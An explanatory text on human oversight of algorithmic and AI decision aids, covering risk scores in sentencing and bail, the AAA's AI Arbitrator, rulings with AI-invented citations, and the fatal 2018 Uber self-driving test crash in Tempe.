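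In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see the formula, but he could see the scores and check the 21 answers about his record that came with them. The score might have denied him individual treatment if it had determined the sentence, but it was only one factor among several. A tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women, and Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

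The justices did limit how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every background report that includes COMPAS scores must now warn the judge in writing that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately label minority offenders high-risk. The warning must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin offenders and that COMPAS was intended for prison and probation decisions. The justices expected officials to update the warning as new studies appeared.

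Two justices agreed with the result but wanted more clarity. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and noted that the main opinion used the words interchangeably. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe, although neither side's lawyers could explain much about how COMPAS worked.

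### Telling a factor from the deciding factor

The distinction between considering a risk score and letting it decide the outcome is hard to enforce, partly because any factor with real weight must sometimes change the outcome. Suppose a judge adds up points in favor of prison and imposes a prison sentence when the total reaches 10. If the crime and the offender's history come to 8 points and a high risk score adds 3, the score has determined the outcome. If the score adds so little that it never changes a sentence, the judge has no reason to read it.

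The ruling has the same difficulty. It allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to decide who goes there. Suppose two men commit the same crime and have similar histories, and a judge diverts only the one with the low score. The other man goes to prison, and the two differ only in their scores.

The requirement of independent support is easier to enforce, because an appeal court can check whether the judge's other reasons would justify the sentence without the score. But the same facts often justify several different sentences. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 and a half years. A judge who found four years and six years equally defensible could choose six because of a high score, then truthfully list enough other reasons to support it.

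The main evidence that the score made no difference in Loomis's case came from the judge who used it. At a later hearing he said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may well have been right, since the shooting charges and Loomis's failures on supervision also counted against Loomis. But he could not be sure what he would have thought without the score, any more than the doctors who saw a language model's diagnosis first could be sure what they would have thought without it.

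As with those doctors, it would help if judges recorded a provisional sentence before opening the score. An appeal court would then have better evidence than the judge's memory, though a judge could game the procedure. The written warning helps much less, because a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about a tool still doesn't know whether to treat a score of 9 as an 8 or as a 4.

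### A randomised trial in Dane County

By studying many cases, researchers can measure effects of risk scores that an appeal court cannot see in a single case. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a team from Harvard and other universities arranged for judges to receive the PSA in a random half of eligible cases at the first hearing after arrest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with judges. The trial ran from June 2017 to December 2019, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023). The county then began printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody, a change that the county official Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo. The researchers published their first analysis about a year later.

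The judge had to choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release, and a signature bond, which costs nothing up front. The county used its own table to turn the PSA scores and other information into a recommendation for one of the two. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in their 2024 preprint.

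| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Table recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Cash bail when the table recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the table did not | 15% | 11% |

Judges who saw the recommendation followed it more often, both when it was for cash bail and when it was against. This changed which defendants had to post cash bail but left the number about the same. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, plus or minus about four. At the central estimate, the recommendation changed the bail decision for at least five or six defendants in every 100. Nobody can tell which defendants these were, and in any particular case the judge could sincerely have said that the score was only one factor.

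To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with the fact that one kind of mistake is invisible. If a judge released someone who then missed court, the mistake was on record. If a judge required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, nobody could know. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Let $W$ be the share of defendants who received a signature bond and behaved well, and $U$ the share from whom the judge required bail unnecessarily. Together they make up everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and random assignment makes that total the same, on average, with the score (1) and without it (0). So

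$$W_1 + U_1 = W_0 + U_0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad U_1 - U_0 = W_0 - W_1.$$

If, out of every 100 defendants, judges with the score released 58 who then behaved well and judges without it released 56, unnecessary bail must have fallen by two in 100, even though nobody could identify which defendants were spared it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when they had the risk score. Judges with the score made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges without it, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or an arrest for a new violent crime.

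They also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had been followed automatically. No case was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the recommendation alone would clearly have required more unnecessary bail than the judges did, especially from non-white defendants, without clearly preventing more misconduct. Llama3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judges, but it is old by now and a newer model might do better.

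This comparison tests the county's table as much as the PSA. The table recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judges required it in about 25 percent. If the officials who wrote the table had set a higher threshold for cash bail, the recommendations alone would have led to less unnecessary bail, even with the same scores. The published averages don't show whether the judges were better at spotting who was safe to release or simply more lenient than the table.

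The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how much weight an unnecessary cash bail must carry before the data clearly favour the judge without the score over the recommendation alone. It must count at least 1.63 times as much as a missed hearing, but only 0.35 times as much as an arrest for a violent crime. The second figure is lower partly because only 5 percent of the defendants had such an arrest, so most bail imposed to prevent one is unnecessary. A reader who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail gives the bail a weight of 0.1, at which the data favour neither. The data did not favour the recommendation alone at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

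Some defendants pay cash bail at once and avoid jail, and these are early results from one county. But they fit a wider pattern. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. It made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override that default. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) traced the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and over time the judges drifted back towards their old habits.

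### Two readings of an override

Judges' freedom to depart from a score looks like a safeguard to some writers and a source of error to others.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that someone facing a life-altering decision deserves to have it made by a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. Even a program that always reached the right answer would not give the defendant this kind of respect. On her view, a judge who hears that a 21-year-old defendant looks after his grandmother, and decides that a one-in-five chance of a missed hearing is worth taking, is doing a part of the job that a risk score cannot do.

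Susienka also writes that COMPAS has frequently become a stand-alone tool in practice. Dyevre's review reports modest effects, so this is doubtful as a general claim about judges, although a score can still be decisive for a particular person.

The case against overrides rests on how judges use them. Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Facts that judges knew but the data did not record could explain this gap only if they were systematically worse for Black defendants with the same level of risk, and nobody should assume that without evidence.

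Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), asked whether overrides lead to better predictions. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so they could compare judges who released different shares of similar defendants. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

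In Dane County, by contrast, judges did better than the recommendation. But the two studies covered different courts and tools, and the Dane County recommendation included a harsh local table. Both results are compatible with an algorithm that ranks defendants fairly well and a table that sets the wrong threshold for release. If that is the explanation, a court should let officials revise the table often and be more sceptical of the average judge's hunch about who will flee.

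A study of misconduct also can't fully show whether an override was right, because a judge may override a score for reasons other than risk, and that decision can be right even when the defendant fails to appear. If a judge releases a single mother because jail would put her children in care, and she then misses a hearing, her release counts as a mistake in the study. But the judge may have predicted her risk accurately and decided that keeping the family together was worth it.

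Albright's finding is a problem even under that defence. If overrides express judges' values and not their predictions, equal treatment matters at least as much, and a judge who shows mercy more readily to white defendants than to Black defendants with similar records is applying those values unjustly. Courts could detect this without abolishing discretion by making judges record a reason for every override and comparing the overrides by race. If a judge wrote "she is the children's only carer", a reviewer could check whether the same judge had released other defendants who were their children's only carers.

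Judges also face more pressure to avoid mistaken releases than needless detentions. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation and the defendant commits a violent crime, the mistake is public, and the judge may have to defend it at the next election. Voters, like the researchers, cannot see when a judge has jailed someone needlessly. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame, while a recommendation to detain makes leniency riskier. The judge still has the formal power to decide and owes the defendant reasons, but American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. Someone jailed needlessly for a month can ask for a new bail hearing but will usually get no compensation.

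### When the score itself counts as the decision

European law focuses instead on what the recipient of a score usually does with it. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for details of the data and method behind her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

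The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, but in most of them the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

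The judges in Luxembourg worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of its method, and the bank could not give one because it did not know the method. The ruling makes the agency answerable for the score when the score effectively decides the outcome. In 2025, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that a company cannot simply refuse an explanation by invoking trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no comparable way to get the COMPAS formula examined.

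The SCHUFA ruling does not directly govern criminal courts, because a separate EU directive covers the use of personal data in criminal justice and has its own restriction on solely automated decisions. But the SCHUFA test would be easier to apply to criminal courts than the one in Loomis, since it depends on a pattern of decisions rather than on what one judge remembers thinking. The ruling did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score would meet the test, but the Dane County judges probably would not, because they required cash bail in only about half of the cases in which they saw a recommendation for it.

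## Rulings and awards drafted by AI

A judge who uses a risk score still writes the reasons for the decision. Language models can write those too, and one large dispute-resolution body now has a model draft the whole decision for a person to check and sign. This is formally human-led, because the draft has no effect until the person signs it. But the person starts with an outcome and an argument already written, and someone in a hurry could sign without exercising much judgment.

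In arbitration, a private alternative to court, two sides agree to let a decision-maker, often an experienced lawyer, settle their dispute with a binding "award". The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its "AI Arbitrator" to construction disputes in November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The service takes only two-party cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents, and both sides must opt in.

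### From filing to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set this timetable for a case without a counterclaim.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| File the claim and pay $2,500 | Claimant | – |
| Agree to the process and respond briefly | Respondent | 10 business days |
| Submit arguments and evidence | Claimant | 10 business days |
| Submit arguments and evidence | Respondent | 10 business days |
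| Reply | Claimant | 10 business days |
| Correct the AI's summaries of the case | Both parties | Not specified |
| Draft, review and sign the award | AI, then human arbitrator | 5 business days |

The developers trained the AI on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The AI also chooses which human arbitrator on the AAA's roster will check its work. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA will remove that arbitrator, but the AI also chooses the replacement.

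The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the last stage in more detail. The AI summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summary. The AI then analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. After signing it, she can correct only clerical and arithmetical mistakes.

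The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes this division of labour in several ways. Under the rules, the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision". On its website, the AAA says the tool doesn't decide cases on its own. In a video series, it calls the future of arbitration "AI-led and human-guided". The AI leads in the sense that it proposes an outcome before the arbitrator has to commit to one, but there is no award unless she acts.

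How closely the arbitrator reads the file probably depends on her pay. The claimant's $2,500 covers both her compensation and the AAA's fees. At an assumed $400 an hour, even the full sum would pay for only about six hours to read both sides' evidence, check the AI's analyses and revise the draft.

### The ethical judgement in a building dispute

Suppose a builder claims $80,000 for extra work on a foundation. The contract requires a written order for any extra work, and the owner never signed one, but her emails show that she asked for the work and watched the builder do it. An arbitrator could enforce the clause as written, which keeps contracts predictable and rewards careful paperwork. Or the arbitrator could find that the owner gave up her right to insist on the clause, which stops her from getting the extra work for free. In many places the law leaves room for either result, so the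 arbitrator is partly choosing between predictability and fairness to this builder.

A model trained on past awards will probably propose what most arbitrators decided in similar cases. That may be a reasonable starting point, but the lawyer Omer Er warned in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report) that such training can preserve old biases and suppress new legal arguments. He wants the human arbitrator to be an "active editor" rather than a "passive endorser". In the builder's case, an active editor would at least ask what the emails meant before accepting a draft that rejected the claim for lack of a written order.

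### What the parties cannot see

The parties see the AI's summaries but not its analyses of the key issues or its draft award. A builder who loses therefore cannot tell how much of the AI's reasoning the arbitrator changed, if any. Under the rules, he has also promised not to call the arbitrator or anyone at the AAA to testify. He can request case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential.

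The AAA's public accounts of the service don't include a figure for how often arbitrators revise the drafts. Such a figure would be useful but hard to interpret. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 2 percent of cases, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be inattentive. The AAA could find out which by planting errors in test drafts, as researchers did with mammogram ratings, or by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

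There may be few revisions to count so far. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI Arbitrator had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Two months earlier, Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, said requests to use the tool were flooding in. Both could be true, since a party that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

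The claims about speed also need care. The AAA says the service resolves cases 20 to 25 percent faster and cuts costs by at least 35 percent. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different AAA claim, that the time falls from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a cut of 40 to 50 percent. But the deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting time to correct summaries. If both parties use all their time, the case can't finish in 45 days, however fast the software drafts.

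### Who answers for a bad award

The AAA says that if the AI "gets it wrong", the human arbitrator is responsible for catching the error, and that accountability "stays human". But under the rules, the parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the AAA can be held liable for anything connected with the case. If a careless award costs the builder $80,000, he bears the loss unless a court sets the award aside.

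American arbitrators had broad immunity from lawsuits long before AI, because an arbitrator who feared being sued might favour whichever side had more money for lawyers. That is a good reason to protect an arbitrator's judgement, but a weaker reason to protect the AAA as the supplier of a drafting tool. If the software systematically misread one kind of contract, a lawsuit over that defect would not threaten any arbitrator's independence.

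Courts offer limited help because the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 law that governs most American arbitration, lets a judge overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

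In an early challenge, LaPaglia v. Valve, a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024, well before the AI Arbitrator existed. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed his petition without ruling on the accusation. The case raised no federal question and fell below the $75,000 minimum for the other route into federal court.

### The Quebec award with invented cases

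In August 2025, the Montreal arbitrator Michel Jeanniot decided a healthcare dispute in favour of a public health authority, citing court decisions that an AI tool had invented. On April 22, 2026, in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) says that every legal citation in the award was invented and describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

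Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, but objected because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide the case and write the reasons, as the Commercial Litigation Blog explains. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, traces this entitlement to the maxim "he who decides must hear", since a party has not really had a hearing if one decision-maker hears the case and another decides it.

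The invented cases mattered mainly because they let Sheehan infer that the arbitrator had failed to check his sources or exercise independent judgement, since he can't have read decisions that don't exist. If an arbitrator handed the whole decision to a model that cited only real cases, the parties would have the same complaint by Sheehan's reasoning, but they would probably never find out. As models invent fewer cases, this kind of delegation will become harder to detect without becoming any less common.

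### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

Court staff can cause the same problem without the judge's knowledge. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the sources. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research against his chambers' policy, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had become public before the usual checks.

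The judges, not the intern or the clerk, had to answer publicly. That seems right, because a judge who signs an order vouches for it, and only the judge could have insisted on the checks. But the judges explained themselves most fully to a senator, not to the litigants. Neals then put his oral ban on AI research and drafting in writing. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. That July, the federal courts' administrative office had issued guidance allowing judges and staff to use AI but cautioning them against delegating core judicial functions to it.

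Wingate's new rule would catch an invented case but miss a draft whose citations are all sound and whose conclusion no judge ever considered. The second failure is more serious if judging means more than checking references.

### California's ban on delegation

California has tried to prevent that failure in arbitration with Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. From January 1, 2027, arbitrators there may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. The bill's author wanted decisions "made by people, not algorithms", according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026).

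The ban's literal wording seems to cover an AI that makes "a preliminary decision". The AAA opposed the bill, and the Daily Journal predicted that an earlier version would make the AAA's AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. That version also barred arbitrators from letting AI replace their own analysis of the facts, law and evidence. Legislators later dropped that sentence but kept the general ban. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) points out that the law does not define "decision-making process" or specify whether careful human review makes up for earlier AI involvement.

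The AAA could argue that the arbitrator delegates nothing if she works through the evidence herself and treats the draft as one more submission. Arguing that her process begins only when she reads the draft, after the AI's work, would not be very convincing, because she also edits the issues and comments on the analyses, and the draft is based on those exchanges. Horton thinks the Federal Arbitration Act could override a categorical state ban, so a court may never settle the point.

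The law is less strict with judges. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on AI in a ruling, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Legislators replaced this with an instruction to the state's Judicial Council to revisit its guidance, Standard 10.80. The final text set no deadline for doing so, according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026). Standard 10.80, which is not binding, advises judges to verify AI output, keep confidential information out of public systems and "consider whether to disclose" AI use in material for the public.

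California requires lawyers to tell the judge when they use AI in a court document, but it doesn't require judges to tell lawyers when they use it in a ruling. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is already testing an AI clerk for judges, built by the company Learned Hand on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at least nine other states have pilots. A litigant in Los Angeles could lose a case for reasons drafted by AI without knowing it.

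### The official positions in China and the European Union

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts in an opinion that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference and can stop using the tool at any time. They remain responsible for the judgment, including any mistakes in it. The opinion doesn't specify how much work a judge must do for an AI draft to count as a reference rather than the decision.

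Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it helps a court to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Similar systems used in arbitration are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so a European version of the AI Arbitrator would probably qualify.

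Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems used by courts and arbitrators.

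The AAA's rules already let the arbitrator rewrite the whole award, which is much of what Article 14 requires. But the article mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do, and an arbitrator can have effective tools for oversight and still sign the award after ten minutes without overseeing anything.

### Whether signing the reasons is judging

The case against AI-drafted decisions goes beyond the risk of error. A judge's reasons are supposed to explain what persuaded her. Writing them disciplines her thinking, because she sometimes finds that she cannot justify a conclusion that felt obvious. They also make her answerable, since the losing party can see why he lost and an appeal court can test the argument. If a model writes the reasons and the judge merely finds them acceptable, then on this view she has approved a decision without making it, because the reasons explain the model's output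 and she may have been persuaded by little more than how well the draft read.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* says that a good arbitrator evaluates competing arguments and explains the outcome, and that AI lacks a human's legal judgement and professional responsibility. It concludes that the human must remain responsible for the award. But if those human qualities matter so much, it is odd to involve the human only after the software has proposed an answer.

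The best reply is that law clerks already draft many judicial opinions, and few people think that a judge who signs one has failed to judge. The draft becomes hers when she has checked it against the record and is willing to take responsibility for it. Some arbitrators find this persuasive. Pipkin, in *From Skeptic to Steward*, writes that he became confident in the AI Arbitrator partly because an experienced human would review, revise and sign each award. He helped test the system and the AAA lists him as an arbitrator for it, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

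The comparison with clerks works only if the judge uses the AI as a good judge uses a clerk. Many judges hear the case, reach at least a tentative view and then tell the clerk what to write. The AAA's arbitrator shapes the issues before the AI writes the draft, so she does more than sign it, but the rules do not require her to choose an outcome first. A judge who let a clerk pick the winner in every case and then corrected the prose would also deserve criticism. A reasonable test, whoever wrote the first draft, is whether the arbitrator could explain to the losing builder, in her own words and without looking at the draft, why his emails did not save his claim.

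### Consistency, speed and the right to a human judge

Defenders of AI drafting can also argue that litigants deserve consistent, prompt and affordable decisions as well as personally written reasons. Two builders with the same contract and the same emails should get the same result, and get it while they are still in business. If ordinary arbitration costs too much for a small claim, the builder gets no award and therefore no reasons.

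In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported him. Precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges but failed. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave the newer GPT-5 a question about which state's law applied to an accident. It chose the answer they considered legally correct every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

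If the law should treat likeable and unlikeable defendants alike, the model did better. But judges sometimes respond to sympathetic facts because applying a rule would cause an injustice that nobody foresaw when it was written, and a model that ignores such facts will miss those cases. If the pattern carried over to construction, the AI would tend to reject the builder's claim because there was no written order. A faulty model could also misread a clause in the same way against every builder who uses the service, whereas human arbitrators who misread it will do so in different ways.

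People's right to a human judge is less settled than the official statements suggest. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", but its drafters in 1950 had no reason to specify a human one. American law is unclear even when both sides want an AI arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but that an award with no human sign-off might not be enforceable.

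Whether people can give up the right depends largely on where it comes from. In the Quebec case it came from the parties' choice of a particular arbitrator, so they could presumably give it up. Two construction companies that knowingly choose the AI Arbitrator to save money have partly done so, and they don't seem to wrong anyone. A criminal defendant chooses neither the judge nor the procedure. If Susienka is right that such a defendant deserves a judge who appreciates what is at stake, the state can't meet that duty by having a judge sign reasons written by a model, however consistent they are.

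Even the construction companies have agreed only to an AI draft that a human arbitrator reviews. If she signs it without reading it, they haven't received the review they paid for, and they now have almost no way to prove it. The AAA could give both sides the draft along with the final award, so that they could see what she had changed. Losing parties would search the differences for grounds to complain, which may be why the AAA keeps the draft private.

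## Cars that drive while a human supervises

A person supervising a car that steers itself may have two seconds to intervene, while an arbitrator who doubts an AI's draft has days to check it. The driving is AI-led because the software's choices take effect unless she steps in, but under the car industry's standard labels, she is still the driver.

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the human keeps watching the road. According to the chart in SAE (2022), the human is driving whenever the system is on, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. At level 3, the system drives and the human must take over when prompted. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator, describes the human's role at level 4 as "you ride".

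### Why watching is harder than driving

People who passively watch for rare events get worse at noticing them over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in Britain in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed submarines on their screens. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. It made 12 of these double jumps every half-hour. People missed about 16 percent of them in the first half-hour, about 26 percent in the second, and slightly more after that.

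A road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, but a good driving system makes dangerous mistakes far more rarely than Mackworth's pointer jumped, which makes the supervisor's job harder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the research in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

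Improving the software can therefore prevent fewer crashes than its engineers expect. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 5 percent of them, which means a crash every 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times as reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 40 percent of the mistakes. The car now crashes every 25,000 miles, so crashes have fallen by only a fifth. Each crash will also look more like the supervisor's fault, because she misses a larger share of the mistakes she is there to catch.

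### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise. Uber intended the software to reach level 4, but it was still in development, so Vasquez had to watch the road as constantly as a driver at level 2.

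The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's own data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | Events in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
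| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
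| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Because it kept changing Herzberg's label, it repeatedly treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to detect movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in.

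Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

### The braking that Uber switched off

One of three design decisions that kept the car from braking hard was to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

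Uber's software could also brake, but when it detected an emergency, it first waited one second to check that the hazard was real, without alerting the operator. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within Uber's limits on braking. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to lessen the impact.

The one-second wait was a value judgment, much like the choice of cut-off on a cancer scan. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The fear had some basis, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months. But waiting to avoid needless braking also meant less protection for someone in Herzberg's position, and Uber relied on the operator to compensate for that.

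After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the software to brake even when it could only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's system on. It solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its later software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

### What Vasquez could have done

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. An attentive driver would then have been looking down a straight, lit road with Herzberg in it. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and police found that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance was therefore

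$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ metres},$$

or about 70 feet. That left 173 feet, which the car would cover in about 2.7 seconds, for her to notice Herzberg and hit the brakes. The NTSB's method is more cautious and gives 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, or 3.5 seconds if she had noticed Herzberg as soon as the radar did. Either would probably have been enough.

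Vasquez looked up one second before the impact. The car was then about 60 feet away, so she could not have stopped it in time even if she had reacted instantly. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph limit. She told investigators she had been dealing with the car's tablet, on which operators reported unusual events, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

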